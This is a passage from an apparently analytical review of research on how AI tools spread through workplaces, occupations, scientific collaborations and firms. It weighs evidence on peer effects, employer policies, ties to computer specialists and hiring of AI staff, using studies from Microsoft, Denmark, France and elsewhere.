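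Dillon and colleagues found that coworkers' access to the assistant predicted very little about how often a worker used it. Workers' earlier habits with email, meetings and documents explained 11.8% of the differences in use, and adding the share of coworkers with a licence raised this to 11.9%. Even the largest estimate implies that going from no licensed coworkers to the median share (11.9% of the team) would raise the share of study weeks in which a worker used the assistant by only 0.65 percentage points.

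The firm alone explained 25.6% of the differences in use, more than five times as much as the industry. Average use ranged from 6.3% of weeks at the firm with the lowest use to 75% at the firm with the highest, even though every firm had volunteered for the experiment. Dillon and colleagues suspect that training and management practices explain much of this variation, but they had no data on either.

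This evidence against peer effects is weaker than it looks. A coworker with a licence may never open the assistant, and with so few licences, hardly anyone worked in a team where most people had one. More than 90% of workers with access tried the assistant at least once, so the differences are mostly in how often people used it. Colleagues could matter a lot for first use, as the Microsoft engineers' records suggest, and much less for how often people use a tool afterwards.

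### Learning from others or keeping up with them

People may copy their colleagues because they learn that a tool is useful or because they are afraid of falling behind. *Social Dynamics of AI Adoption* (Bursztyn, Imas and colleagues, 2025) studied this question with US parents instead of workers. Experiments with real stakes measured how much parents would pay to give their teenagers unrestricted AI tools for education. Parents would pay more when use among other teenagers was higher, and social forces raised the amount by over 60%.

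Bursztyn and colleagues conclude that social pressure drove the parents' demand for AI. Information about how many others used AI barely changed the parents' opinion of its quality, so they weren't simply learning that the tools worked. Information about possible harm lowered their opinion of unrestricted AI use and increased their support for a ban in schools, but they still wanted AI for their own children. A parent may prefer that no teenager uses AI and still not want their own child to be the only one without it.

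Homophily and shared circumstances are much less likely to distort an experiment than records of who adopted after whom. But the result is difficult to apply to work, because parents buy AI to help a child compete at school, while employers usually pay for workers' tools and may reward or punish their use. Work resembles the parents' situation most where people compete for promotion or clients. Cat Hicks, a psychologist also quoted by LeadDev, notes that excitement about a tool and fear of looking foolish without it produce the same adoption figures in the short term.

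There is also some evidence that workers learn to use AI from colleagues. For *Beyond Training*, Sahni and Chilton (2025) interviewed ten experienced users of Microsoft 365 Copilot. Eight had learned mainly by trial and error and six from discussions with peers, while seven had ignored the training videos. One discovered a feature when a colleague accidentally typed a Copilot instruction into a meeting chat. Colleagues can also spread mistakes. Some people thought a limit on conversation length was a limit on their total number of attempts, and barely used the tool for fear of running out. But the interviewees were all active users, recruited partly through one another, so we can't estimate from these interviews how many people learned nothing from colleagues or gave up.

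Which occupations influence each other depends partly on whether workers take up AI because they learn from colleagues or because they feel pressure from them. A paralegal who feels pressure to use AI is probably comparing herself with other paralegals, not with software engineers. Pressure would then speed up adoption within an occupation without spreading AI to others. Learning can spread AI between occupations more easily, as when an engineer shows a technical writer how to use an agent, although an engineer's advice about code may not help a paralegal much with contracts.

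### Employers, managers and unofficial use

Colleagues can take up AI together because of their employer, without influencing each other. In late 2024, Humlum and Vestergaard (2026, *Still Waters, Rapid Currents*) surveyed 25,000 Danish workers at 7,000 workplaces, in 11 occupations highly exposed to AI chatbots. They compared workers of similar age, sex and experience in the same occupation.

| What the employer did | Had used a chatbot at work (%) |
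|---|---|
| Nothing | 41 |
| Provided a company chatbot only | 57 |
| Gave training only | 69 |
| Encouraged use only | 76 |
| All three | 93 |

Daily use was 7% where the employer did nothing and 28% where it did all three. A researcher could easily mistake this difference for a peer effect. As a made-up example, suppose half of all workplaces encourage chatbots and 76% of their workers use them, while the other half do nothing and 41% use them. Suppose also that no worker copies another. If you pick two people from the same workplace, the second has a 64% chance of using a chatbot if the first does, and a 51% chance if the first doesn't. A researcher who left out the employer's policy would attribute the 13-point gap to colleagues.

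Humlum and Vestergaard call their comparison descriptive, and the causes could run the other way. Managers may encourage chatbots after noticing that their staff already use them, or keen users may look for employers who allow them. Keen users may also be more likely to notice a policy. However, the results held when the researchers used coworkers' reports of the policy instead, and when they adjusted for the firm's size, age and productivity and for workers' detailed tasks. Encouragement seems likely to have some effect, but probably less than the 35-point gap between 41% and 76%.

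Within an occupation, a firm's measurable traits accounted for only 1.3% of the differences in employer encouragement, so otherwise similar firms made different choices. The 11 occupations accounted for 10.6% of the differences in encouragement. Because employers encourage some occupations more than others, occupations with the same task exposure could have different levels of adoption regardless of how close they are to AI producers.

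Workers may also take up AI because their managers use it. *The Organizational Transmission of AI* (Makridis, 2026) uses a Gallup panel of more than 30,000 American employees surveyed since 2023. By the first quarter of 2026, just over 40% of senior leaders used AI frequently, compared with just over 20% of employees who managed nobody. This gap is weak evidence that staff copy their bosses, because it could also arise if leaders spend more of their day on writing and analysis, which AI does well. The evidence on engineers' managers at Microsoft is more informative because the researchers observed them using the tool before their staff did, but a manager who uses a tool may also tell the team to use it.

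Makridis also found that growth in frequent use since 2024 came from occasional users, not from people who had never used AI. This doesn't necessarily contradict the earlier calculation that new users accounted for most of the growth in AI-assisted hours. That calculation counted people who had used AI in the past week, so someone who went from monthly to weekly use would often have counted as new. If most future growth comes from occasional users, estimates of how colleagues affect first use will become less useful for forecasts.

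Employers only partly determine whether workers use AI. *Low Barriers, High Stakes* (2026), from the German research institute ZEW, reports a survey of nearly 10,000 employees, in which 64% used AI tools but only 20% used them frequently. The 64% is roughly double the rates that Bick and colleagues found for generative AI in Europe, so the question probably covered more kinds of AI. Use depended more on workers' skills than on their workplace or region. ZEW's *Employees Use AI* reports that employees use most AI applications at work informally, without their employer introducing them.

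This seems to contradict Dillon and colleagues, who found that the firm mattered most, but the two studies covered different tools. Anyone with a browser can try a free chatbot, while an assistant that reads a company's emails needs a licence and the company's permission. Agents that need access to company files are more like the email assistant, so employers should matter more for agents than they did for the first chatbots.

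### AI changes who works with whom

Rizzo (2026), in *The Effects of Generative AI on Collaboration and Social Networks*, found that AI can change the ties between people, which network forecasts usually treat as fixed while the technology spreads. He followed more than 12,000 knowledge workers for 13 months while they received Microsoft Copilot in stages. Copilot users spent more time collaborating and interacted with more colleagues. Their networks also became less clustered, meaning fewer of their contacts were in touch with each other. But they concentrated more of their collaboration on colleagues they already worked with closely.

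These changes could affect the spread of AI in opposite ways. New contacts who don't know each other may link separate groups, which helps a tool reach more people. More time with familiar colleagues keeps much of the influence within the same group. In the earlier example, occupation T had a weight of 0.05 on software developers and 0.9 on itself, and its adoption rose from 10% to 18.1% in one period. If T's weight on developers doubled to 0.1 and its weight on itself fell to 0.85, adoption would rise to 19.0%. The difference is small over one period, but it would matter more if ties kept shifting.

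Rizzo compared workers who had received Copilot with those still waiting for it, and separately used an instrumental variable, something that affects AI use but should affect collaboration only through that use. Both methods address the concern that sociable people may adopt AI sooner. They could still give biased estimates if the company gave Copilot first to teams whose projects were about to require more contact.

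Other evidence is mixed. The randomised field experiment in *GenAI adoption increases the density of knowledge and collaboration networks* had results in the same direction as Rizzo's. Counts (2026), in *Adoption of Generative AI in the Workplace*, found that among heavy AI users at several large companies, communication rose by 7.1% while actions such as writing documents rose by 21.2%, so communication became a smaller share of their activity. The MIT Initiative on the Digital Economy reports that open-source developers worked more independently when they used GitHub Copilot. *AI-Induced Social Erosion* (2026) found that using AI for work tasks made people less inclined to ask colleagues for help, though intentions may not match behaviour.

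Rizzo's figures deserve more weight than the last result because they record actual contact. But people also pick up tips about a new tool by asking for help, so more meetings don't guarantee more learning. Estimates of peer effects are more reliable when researchers measure ties before the tool arrives, as Murphy-Hill and colleagues did for code reviewers. If researchers measure ties afterwards, AI users will appear to have more connections partly because they use AI, and those connections may look like the cause of their adoption.

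### From one occupation to the next

The subjects of the Microsoft study are all software engineers with similar tasks, so differences in task exposure between occupations can't explain why some started using AI earlier than others. This makes the study useful for detecting peer effects, but it also means the study can't show whether social ties or task exposure better predict which occupation AI will reach next.

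Closeness to AI producers hardly varies either, because even engineers with no colleagues using Copilot CLI work for Microsoft, which is an AI producer. Microsoft staff may also feel more pressure to use their employer's products than nurses or lawyers would. The results show that adoption can follow working ties even among people who are all close to AI producers, but not whether it does among people further from them.

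In the earlier example, b set how strongly ties raise adoption, and developers' influence put occupation P ahead of T even though T had higher exposure. Suppose instead that workers in P and T have ties only within their own occupation, while b stays at 0.4. After one period, P's adoption rises from 10% to 15.9% and T's to 17.2%. Both occupations adopt faster than they would without peer effects, but T comes first, as its task exposure predicts. Exposure can therefore decide the order even when colleagues strongly influence each other.

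A peer effect estimated among engineers probably also overstates the effect of contact between engineers and people in other occupations. One engineer can copy another's instructions to a coding agent almost word for word. A claims handler who watches an engineer use the agent learns that agents can do impressive things, but still has to work out how to use one on a claim.

Microsoft's records could help to measure influence between occupations. Many of its lawyers, technical writers and marketing staff presumably share a skip-level manager or regular meetings with engineers. Researchers could record those ties before a new agent arrives, then make the comparison suggested earlier between people with the same licence but different amounts of contact with developers. If technical writers whose engineering colleagues used the agent a lot started using it earlier than other technical writers,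 that would be much better evidence that AI spreads between occupations than finding that engineers copy each other.

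## Do professions that work with computer specialists adopt AI sooner?

Scientists are the easiest group in which to study whether AI spreads from computer specialists to other professions, because their papers show who has worked with whom. For other kinds of work, a rougher test is whether firms that employ more computing engineers are more likely to use AI.

Many computer specialists don't build AI. An engineer who runs a retailer's databases, for example, probably just hears about it before the retailer's accountants do. Working with her is therefore a looser tie to AI than working with people who build it. Even if working with computer specialists had only a weak effect on adoption, working with AI producers could have a stronger one.

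### Scientists who had worked with AI users

*Drivers and Barriers of AI Adoption and Use in Scientific Research* (Bianchini, Müller and Pelletier, 2023) studied scientists outside computer science who published their first AI paper between 2012 and 2020. It searched OpenAlex, a database of more than 230 million scientific articles, and counted a paper as an AI paper if its title or abstract contained one of 47 terms for AI techniques. In those years, using AI usually meant machine learning. For example, a team might train a model on its own data to find tumours in scans, which took programming skills that many doctors and biologists lacked.

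Bianchini and colleagues matched 23,918 first-time AI users with scientists who had never published an AI paper. The scientists in each pair had started publishing in the same year and field, and both published in the same field in the year when one of them first used AI, so they were at the same career stage and could have used the same techniques. The researchers then compared the co-authors each had worked with in earlier years.

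| Average for each group | Used AI | Did not use AI |
|---|---|---|
| Past co-authors who had published an AI paper | 14.6 | 9.3 |
| Past co-authors who had published in a computer science journal | 27.8 | 21.1 |
| Past co-authors who had done neither | 155.6 | 146.8 |
| Share working at an institution specialised in AI | 10% | 5% |

To separate these influences, the researchers estimated how much each one changes the chance that a given member of a pair is the AI user. Two scientists with the same traits would each have a 50% chance. If they are otherwise alike, having twice as many past co-authors with AI experience as the other raises a scientist's chance to about 63%, while having twice as many from computer science raises it to only 52%. Working at an institution specialised in AI, meaning one of the top 10% by share of AI papers, raises it to 64%.

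The paper's text gives much larger effects for co-authors. For example, it reports that having 10% more co-authors with AI experience is associated with 130% higher odds of adoption. That figure comes from a mistake in converting logarithms, and the correct one is about 8%.

Experience with AI therefore mattered much more than a background in computing. The 52% probably understates the role of computer scientists, since many of them also have AI experience. But a co-author with AI experience could just as well be another biologist. Perhaps a few biologists learn about AI from computer scientists and then tell other biologists about it. If so, an occupation's contact with its own early users may predict adoption better than its contact with developers.

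Bianchini and colleagues think contact helps mainly by passing on "about-knowledge", fairly simple facts about what another field can do. A biologist can realise that a model could sort her microscope images without knowing how to train one. Scientists who had worked with more first-time authors were also more likely to adopt AI, possibly because younger researchers had learned the techniques as students.

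Usefulness matters too. Bianchini and colleagues cite a *Nature* survey of more than 1,600 researchers, in which most scientists without AI experience said they did not find AI useful for their research. Among those who had tried AI, 80% named a lack of skills or skilled researchers as an obstacle to using it more.

The study comes fairly close to comparing ties with task exposure. Besides data on co-authors, it measures how often the topics of a scientist's earlier papers appear together with AI, a rough substitute for an exposure score. Data on co-authors improved the model's fit about seven times as much as data on the scientist's own work, including those topics. However, the researchers had already matched scientists by field, which removes most of the variation an exposure score would normally explain. The comparison shows that ties help predict who adopts AI within a field, but not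 whether they help predict which field adopts it next.

### Did the ties cause the adoption?

Bianchini and colleagues warn that their results are correlations. A scientist who prefers work with large datasets may seek out computer scientists and also use AI, even if her co-authors don't influence her. Publication delays are another problem. A chemist who began an AI project in 2016 might publish a small paper with her new computer science partner in 2017 and the AI paper in 2018. The partnership would then appear to come before her use of AI, although she found the partner because she had already decided to use it.

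A scientist can also count as adopting AI by joining a team in which someone else does the AI work. The researchers compared AI and non-AI papers that the same scientists published in the year they first used AI. The AI papers averaged 3.1 authors from computer science, compared with 2.2 on the other papers, and 2.8 authors with AI experience, compared with 1.7. Both groups of papers averaged 8.5 authors from outside computing. In such a team, the computer scientist may be a necessary part of the work rather than a colleague whose example the others follow.

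This difference affects forecasts. If biologists need a specialist to use AI at all, adoption depends on how many specialists are available. If they only need to hear what AI can do, one colleague may be enough to tell a whole department, and each new user can tell others.

### Using AI a second time

About half of the first-time users published another AI paper. To find out why, Bianchini and colleagues compared 13,211 pairs of scientists who had first used AI in the same year and field. Only one scientist in each pair used it again. Past co-authors with AI experience still helped, but less. Having twice as many of these co-authors raised a scientist's chance of being the repeat user from 50% to about 55%.

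However, scientists who wrote their first AI paper with three computer scientists had about 10% lower odds of using AI again than those who wrote it with none. The researchers suggest that these scientists relied on their coauthors' skills without learning them, and that teams from such different fields are hard to keep together. Another possible explanation is that teams bring in several computer scientists for unusually difficult, one-off projects.

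Murphy-Hill et al. saw a similar weakening at Microsoft, where engineers' department colleagues and managers were better predictors of whether the engineers would try an AI agent than of whether they would keep using it. The agreement between the two studies is encouraging because one tracked scientists writing about AI in papers and the other tracked engineers typing commands. Ties to people who know AI may be more useful for forecasting first use than depth of use.

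These results describe AI before ChatGPT. Extending the data to 2026 would not bring them up to date, because searching titles and abstracts for AI terms would miss much of the use that matters now. For example, a biologist who asks a chatbot to write her analysis code has little reason to mention it in an abstract.

### Computing engineers in French firms

Fontanelli, Calvino and colleagues (2025), in *Human after all*, studied whether a firm's mix of occupations affects its use of AI. They combined staff records with a survey of about 9,000 French firms with at least 10 employees. In the survey, 11% of firms reported using software or equipment containing AI in 2018, such as image recognition or decision support. Engineers in information and communication technology (ICT) made up an average of 6.0% of staff in firms that used AI and 1.5% in other firms.

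This difference alone doesn't show that engineers lead firms to adopt AI, because a firm that plans to use AI may hire engineers for the purpose. Fontanelli and colleagues dealt with this by using each firm's staffing in 2011, when very few French firms would have been planning for AI. This is an instrumental variable, like the one in Rizzo's study of collaboration, and it works in two steps:

1. They predicted each firm's 2018 share of ICT engineers from its 2011 staffing. A firm with 10 percentage points more ICT engineers in 2011 had about 8 points more in 2018, other things equal.
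2. They related this predicted share, instead of the actual one, to AI use in 2018. Engineers whom a firm hired later because of its AI plans do not affect the prediction.

A firm whose share of ICT engineers was 10 percentage points higher was about 1.5 points more likely to use AI. None of the other five occupational groups, not even ICT technicians, had a clear effect.

The instrument is valid only if staffing in 2011 affected AI use in 2018 solely through staffing in 2018. This would fail if, for example, a manager who liked data hired engineers in 2011 and bought AI in 2018 without needing the engineers for it. The researchers controlled for firm size, age, exports, broadband and business software, but they had no measure of management. The result held when they left out the largest and most productive firms. When they left out firms in computing and related industries, the estimate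 stayed about the same size but became less certain.

Firms with a larger share of ICT engineers were more likely both to buy AI and to build their own. A 10-point increase in that share raised the chance of buying AI by about 0.95 points and the chance of building it by about 0.54 points. Because only 2.8% of firms built AI, while 9.6% bought it, the effect on building was proportionally larger. The estimate for buying is only marginally significant, and the researchers advise caution because they had to improvise the method for this part. If the estimate is right, a firm benefits from having its own engineers even when a supplier has done most of the technical work.

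Fontanelli and colleagues calculated the effect of giving firms without AI as many ICT engineers as the average AI user in their sector. This would take about 216,000 more engineers, equal to over half the number already working in the firms covered, and would raise the average chance of using AI only from 10.1% to 10.6%. In ICT services, the chance would rise from 17.5% to 24.9%. The researchers attribute the small average effect partly to AI's early stage, since few firms of any kind used it in 2018.

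The study also doesn't show who within the firm used AI. In a firm with many engineers, the engineers may use AI while the accountants don't. Firms with engineers may also be better at noticing the AI in software they already have. To test whether AI spreads from engineers to accountants, researchers would need the same staffing data and data on each worker's AI use.

### Graduates in Danish firms

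Pulito, Pytlikova and colleagues (2026), in *Who Adopts AI?*, surveyed Danish firms with at least five employees in 2023 and 2024 and linked their answers to 2022 staff records. They distinguished older "core AI", which includes machine learning, language processing, machine vision and voice recognition, from generative AI such as chatbots. About 31% of firms used core AI, while about 50% used generative AI in 2024, the only year the survey asked about it.

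Pulito and colleagues conclude that firms' use of core AI is linked to employing graduates in science, technology, engineering and mathematics (STEM), and their use of generative AI to employing graduates in other subjects. The link is clear for generative AI, where a firm whose share of non-STEM graduates was 10 percentage points higher was about 3.1 percentage points more likely to use it than firms of similar size, industry and digital equipment.

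The link between STEM graduates and core AI is weaker than this summary suggests. A 10-point higher share of STEM graduates was associated with a 1.6-point higher chance of using core AI, but the same increase in the share of other graduates was associated with a 1.8-point higher chance. After the researchers also controlled for the shares of women and immigrants, the STEM figure fell to 1.0 and was no longer statistically significant, while the figure for other graduates hardly changed. In a separate analysis, a program that chose the best predictors from a long list did select STEM graduates for core AI, so the link may still be real.

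Firms that employed more people with STEM training but no degree were less likely to use either kind of AI. This group probably includes many skilled tradespeople, so not every STEM qualification is a sign of closeness to AI.

Twenty-three percent of firms didn't know whether they used core AI, and Pulito and colleagues counted them as non-users. If firms with more graduates know more about their own software, some of the apparent effect of graduates on adoption is only better reporting. A firm may also count as a user of generative AI just because a few employees open ChatGPT on their own.

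Pulito and colleagues also used the Danish data to test exposure scores. They calculated each firm's exposure from its mix of occupations in 2015 and checked whether it predicted core AI use in 2023 or 2024.

| Exposure score | Change in core AI use for one standard deviation more exposure (points) | Statistically significant? |
|---|---|---|
| Engberg and colleagues (2024) | +8.9 | Yes |
| Felten, Raj and Seamans (2021) | +6.9 | Marginally |
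| Eloundou and colleagues (2023) | +3.8 | No |
| Webb (2019) | +0.7 | No |

The best score, which tracks AI's yearly progress on standard tests, comes from a team that included three of the four researchers. Eloundou's score did poorly here, even though a version of it explained half the differences in generative AI use between American occupations. This is unsurprising because raters built it for large language models, while the Danish test covers older AI. The exposure score used in a forecast should be made for the kind of AI in question.

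Pulito and colleagues did not include the share of STEM graduates in the exposure test, so it doesn't show whether that share or exposure better predicts AI use. They have most of the data needed to compare the two in one model of generative AI use in 2024. The results would still be about firms, and a forecaster would have to work out which occupations inside them use AI.

### Using ChatGPT for other people's jobs

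Chatbots may also reduce the need to know a specialist by doing some of the specialist's work. OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, examined this in *Work at the Frontier* (Chin and Richmond, July 2026). The study analysed over 800,000 work-related messages from American users in eight occupational groups, from engineering and finance to design and law. Users had stated their roles when they signed up for ChatGPT Business. The researchers used ChatGPT to match each message to a work activity in O\*NET, then checked which occupations normally do that activity.

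They classed 61.5% of messages as generic, such as writing emails, because most of the occupational groups do this work. Another 21.8% were about the user's own occupation and 16.8% about another. Of the non-generic messages, 43.5% were about another occupation's work. That share was 77% for customer service workers and 75% for designers.

Engineering tasks made up an average of 7.4% of messages from people in other occupations, second only to marketing tasks at 8.9%, while design tasks made up 1.7%. Among finance and customer service workers, engineering tasks accounted for 20 to 22% of messages that weren't generic. Fixing problems with computer applications was one of the three most common engineering tasks in every occupation group outside engineering.

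This spread happens without any visible help from engineers. Cantillan and Bucca's gravity model treats skills as spreading more easily between similar occupations, but a chatbot lets a salesperson attempt an engineer's task even if their jobs are very different and the salesperson knows no engineers. People with less access to specialists could even be more likely to use chatbots this way. Among people who sent a medium number of messages, those in organisations with 2 to 5 ChatGPT accounts sent 18.9% of their messages about another occupation's work, compared with 16.3% for those in organisations with more than 100 accounts. Chin and Richmond suggest that people in small organisations have fewer colleagues to ask.

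That difference is only 2.5 points, and it did not appear consistently among the heaviest users. The number of accounts is also a poor measure of a firm's size, since a large company may have bought only five accounts. Still, the idea is worth testing because, contrary to producer proximity, it predicts that a marketer with no developer nearby would use AI more for coding than one who sits beside a developer.

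The 43.5% figure may exaggerate how far people go beyond their own jobs. Chin and Richmond list discussing products with customers as a customer service task that other occupations take on, especially marketers, but most marketers would probably call it part of their job. The researchers also don't know whether anyone used the AI's answers, how good they were or what users would have done without AI. OpenAI's *How AI is expanding what people do at work* (2026) nevertheless presents the pattern as users expanding their roles, which goes further than the data support. OpenAI also has a commercial interest in showing that ChatGPT lets people do more.

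Everyone in the study already used ChatGPT, so the study cannot show which occupations adopted it sooner. It is mainly useful here as evidence that a person can start using AI for technical work without a specialist's help.

### Did specialists matter less for chatbots?

Specialists may matter more for some AI technologies than for others, which would explain all these results. Early AI required people who could prepare data and train models, so professions that worked with them had an advantage. Anyone can open a chatbot, so the advantage shrank. It may grow again with AI agents, because someone has to connect them to an organisation's files and software.

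In terms of the earlier hazard model, this is a claim about the ratio of b, the strength of ties, to a, the strength of exposure. In the invented example, occupation P had closer ties to developers and occupation T had higher exposure. After one period, P leads if b is more than about 1.1 times a. Here are three made-up sets of values:

| Technology | a | b | P after one period (%) | T after one period (%) |
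|---|---|---|---|---|
| Early machine learning | 0.02 | 0.30 | 21.7 | 14.8 |
| Chatbots | 0.30 | 0.10 | 27.1 | 32.7 |
| Agents that need setting up | 0.10 | 0.30 | 25.3 | 20.6 |

The ties are the same in every row, but the order of occupations changes twice. If this explanation is correct, a forecaster who estimated b from the spread of machine learning would rank occupations wrongly for chatbots.

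There is reasonably good evidence for the first step, that specialists helped people adopt early AI. It comes from two very different settings, French firms and scientists worldwide. The French study rules out that firms hired the engineers because they already planned to use AI, but neither study rules out that some firms and scientists were more interested in data than others.

The second step, that specialists matter less for chatbots, is plausible but harder to prove. Chatbots need little adaptation to each profession. According to the Harvard Gazette (2025), the economist David Deming found that workers in nearly every occupation use ChatGPT for much the same activities, mainly documenting information, making decisions and solving problems. The large share of generic messages in OpenAI's data supports the same conclusion. If a lawyer and a salesperson both use ChatGPT to summarise documents,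 neither needs an engineer to adapt it to their work.

The Danish results seem to support this step, since non-STEM graduates predict the use of generative AI, but task exposure would predict the same result. Graduates in law, business or languages spend much of their time reading and writing, which chatbots do well. They could be the first to use chatbots because chatbots help them most, even if contact with engineers matters as much as before. Non-STEM graduates predict the use of core AI too, so the results may also reflect education in general.

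Digital equipment is also linked to the use of generative AI in Denmark as strongly as to the use of older, "core" AI. A firm one standard deviation higher on an index of how much of its information it stores digitally was about 8 points more likely to use core AI and 9 points more likely to use generative AI. Firms that considered cloud services important were 7 points more likely to use core AI and 12 points more likely to use generative AI. Pulito and colleagues measured this equipment at the same time as AI use, so it may be partly a result of adoption. But the link should be weaker for generative AI if chatbots needed no preparation.

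The American survey is also inconclusive, because public relations specialists adopted AI more than their exposure predicted, by about the same margin as software developers.

### Will agents need specialists again?

None of these studies measures how contact with specialists affects the use of AI agents outside computing. The French results are the best guide, because ICT engineers seemed to help firms even when they bought AI from a supplier. A law firm with its own engineers, for example, could more easily connect an agent to its files and check that the agent doesn't send confidential documents to the wrong place.

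If engineers matter in this way, personal contact with them may not be the main factor. The firm's engineers could set up an agent for every paralegal, including those they have never met. Adoption would then depend on whether an occupation's employers have engineers, and friendships or meetings between the two occupations would be the wrong thing for a forecaster to measure.

Employers still look for AI skills mainly in technical occupations. For *Occupational Convergence or Divergence?*, Hilman and Koltai (2026) collected job advertisements in ten countries between December 2025 and May 2026. Between three-quarters and four-fifths of vacancies related to AI were in STEM occupations, and many of them listed programming languages such as Python. Employers may expect specialists to set up the AI. These figures are weak evidence of which occupations use AI, because the researchers searched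 for terms such as "machine learning" and "predictive analytics". An advertisement for a marketing assistant who will use a chatbot every day might not include either term.

Computer specialists may not become important to adoption again, for two reasons. Chatbots already help non-engineers with engineering tasks, so a paralegal may be able to set up a simple agent with another AI system's help. Suppliers can also do the setup, and they will have a reason to make it easier if customers without engineers are slow to buy. Someone in the firm would still have to permit the use of confidential files, but that person might be a partner or a compliance officer with no technical training.

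In the Danish data, once a firm had adopted core AI, its size, digital equipment, foreign ownership and wages predicted how many other advanced technologies it used, but the education of its staff no longer clearly did. Spreading AI through an organisation may therefore depend more on resources and management than on specialists. Many firms have not spread it far. Among American firms that used AI in any business function, 57% used it in only one to three, according to a working paper by researchers at the Census Bureau and the University of Maryland, reported by TechInformed.

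A good test would follow paralegals at law firms with and without their own engineers that are otherwise similar in size, clients and software. If specialists matter for agents but not for chatbots, about the same share of paralegals should use chatbots in both groups, while agents should spread earlier in the firms with engineers. If both technologies spread earlier in those firms, the more likely explanation is that the firms are more interested in technology in general.

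## Do firms and places connected to AI producers adopt it sooner?

A law firm without engineers can still be connected to AI producers through its suppliers, business partners and new hires. Researchers have looked for these connections in website links, software purchases, job moves and geography. Most of these data describe whole firms or places, so they can't show which occupations use AI, but they cover far more of the economy than one employer's records or a database of scientific papers.

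### Firms that link to AI companies

In *Epidemic effects in the diffusion of emerging digital technologies*, Dahlke, Beck and colleagues (2023) searched more than 1.1 million company websites in Germany, Austria and Switzerland for signs of AI. They trained a language model to rate how much AI knowledge each paragraph showed, and counted a firm as an adopter if it presented AI as a core part of its products or processes. They also mapped the links between the websites of 380,805 firms.

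They call the model "epidemic" because knowledge of a technology can pass between firms like an infection, so that each adopter makes further adoption more likely. It has three channels:

- Mimetic pressure is the urge to copy. A machine builder notices that many competitors or local firms use AI and does the same, perhaps without ever talking to them.
- Direct transmission is learning from a partner. The machine builder works with a company that knows a lot about AI and finds out how to use it.
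- Relational embeddedness is a firm's position in the whole network through which knowledge of AI travels. A machine builder with many well-connected partners can hear about AI from several directions.

Dahlke and colleagues found that adoption was related to all three channels. How much a firm gained from a partner depended on the strength of their link, the partner's knowledge and the similarity of their fields. Strong links seemed to work even over long distances. The adopters formed a rather closed group, which the researchers expect to slow the spread of AI to other firms.

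The websites date from 2022, so the study can't show whether the links came before the AI. If a logistics company buys an image-recognition system and then links to the supplier, the link will look like the reason for the purchase. The method is also better at finding AI producers than ordinary users, because a company that sells AI software will mention it throughout its website, while an accounting firm whose staff check invoices with AI may never mention it. Some of the clustering probably comes from AI companies linking to one another. The researchers checked their results against a survey of almost 1,400 Swiss firms, but the answers were from 2019 and 2020.

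Few later studies have tested these channels. *Toward a new AI winter* (2026) calls research on how AI spreads "surprisingly underdeveloped" and lists the study by Dahlke and colleagues among only a few quantitative models. Mimetic pressure now has some experimental support. In an experiment reported by the UCLA Anderson Review, firms that learned how many others were investing in AI planned to put 10.13% of their investment into it over the next year, compared with 8.33% in the control group. The effect came mostly from firms that had badly underestimated adoption in their own country. Figures for foreign adoption made no clear difference.

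These were plans rather than purchases. Still, a firm can feel this kind of pressure without knowing any AI producers, because it only needs news about its rivals. Mimetic pressure would therefore speed up adoption among similar firms in one country without making those closest to AI producers adopt sooner than the rest.

### Employees who bring their tools with them

People who change jobs may take AI tools to their next employer. Ramp, an American provider of corporate cards and expense software, studied this in *Am I just a teck stack to you*, which combines payments by 50,657 Ramp customers between 2022 and 2026 with public career profiles. A firm counts as adopting a tool when it first pays the vendor, one of 56 AI companies ranging from OpenAI and Anthropic to small specialist suppliers.

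Ramp followed experienced software engineers, data analysts, scientists and other technical staff as they changed jobs. It called a worker a "carrier" of a tool if their previous employer already paid for it, then checked whether the new employer started paying for it within a year.

Ramp estimates that carriers account for about 15% of the adoption its model explains. It attributes the other 85% to "ambient" exposure, which it measures by the vendor's market share and describes as word of mouth. But market share also grows with advertising, low prices and good products, so the 85% isn't an estimate of peer effects.

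The split is also hard to interpret. Ramp reports that its model holds constant everything about a given vendor in a given month. A vendor normally has only one market share in any month, so there would be no variation left to estimate the effect of market share. The calculation makes sense only if Ramp measured market share separately for different groups of firms, such as industries, and Ramp doesn't say in the post whether it did.

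Ramp's more useful finding is that carriers matter most for little-known tools. Once a tool had somewhere between 1% and 5% of the market, hiring someone who had used it made much less difference. Part of this pattern arises because Ramp compares odds. Suppose a carrier always adds 4 percentage points to the chance that a firm adopts a tool. The odds become 5.2 times as high for a tool that 1% of firms would otherwise adopt, but only 1.3 times as high for one that 20% would otherwise adopt. However, Ramp plotted the plain probabilities for Granola, an AI note-taking app, and found that the gap between firms with and without a carrier shrank there too.

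The true effect of carriers could be larger or smaller than Ramp's estimate. Ramp can identify a carrier only if both employers are its customers, so it misses some. But as Ramp acknowledges, engineers often move between similar firms that would have bought the same tools anyway. A firm may also hire an engineer because it already plans to use a tool she knows.

These data mainly show which vendor a firm picks. A firm that switches from OpenAI to Anthropic counts as a new adopter, even if its staff have used AI for years. The new hires in the data are also all technical staff, so the data don't show whether hiring a lawyer or accountant has the same effect. But new AI agents start out little known, so engineers who change jobs could influence which employers get them first.

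### Hiring people who build AI

Wang, Feng and Sun (2025), in *AI Spillover is Different*, studied a closer connection to AI producers, which firms form by hiring AI specialists from other firms. They searched the job titles and descriptions in about 460 million American job records from 2010 to 2023 for terms related to AI, and identified 1.2 million AI specialists. For each of 3,502 public companies, they then measured how much AI work was done at the firms from which it had hired specialists in the previous five years.

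Wang and colleagues tested whether companies with a larger "AI pool" sold more than others in their industry with the same capital, materials and staff. A company's AI pool is the average share of staff working on AI at the firms its specialists came from, weighted by how many came from each. If an insurer hired six specialists from a firm where 2% of the staff work on AI and four from a firm where 0.5% do, its pool is 0.6 × 2% + 0.4 × 0.5%, or 1.4%.

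They did, but the effect was small. I read the estimate as an elasticity, which would mean that doubling the pool is associated with about 0.35% higher sales.

  

Earlier studies found an effect four to six times as large for ordinary IT staff. But IT staff made up about 2% of the workforce and AI specialists only 0.2%, so Wang and colleagues estimate that the effect of AI specialists, relative to their numbers, is two to three times that of IT staff.

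The study's main conclusion is that firms gain from hiring AI specialists only if the specialists come from companies that experiment a lot or from "flat" companies, which have few layers of management. The measure of flatness is questionable because it mostly reflects size. It divides the number of employees by the number of management levels, which is capped at 12. A retailer with 120,000 employees and 12 levels scores 10,000, while a start-up with 60 employees and 6 levels scores 10. The result may therefore only mean that specialists from large companies are more valuable.

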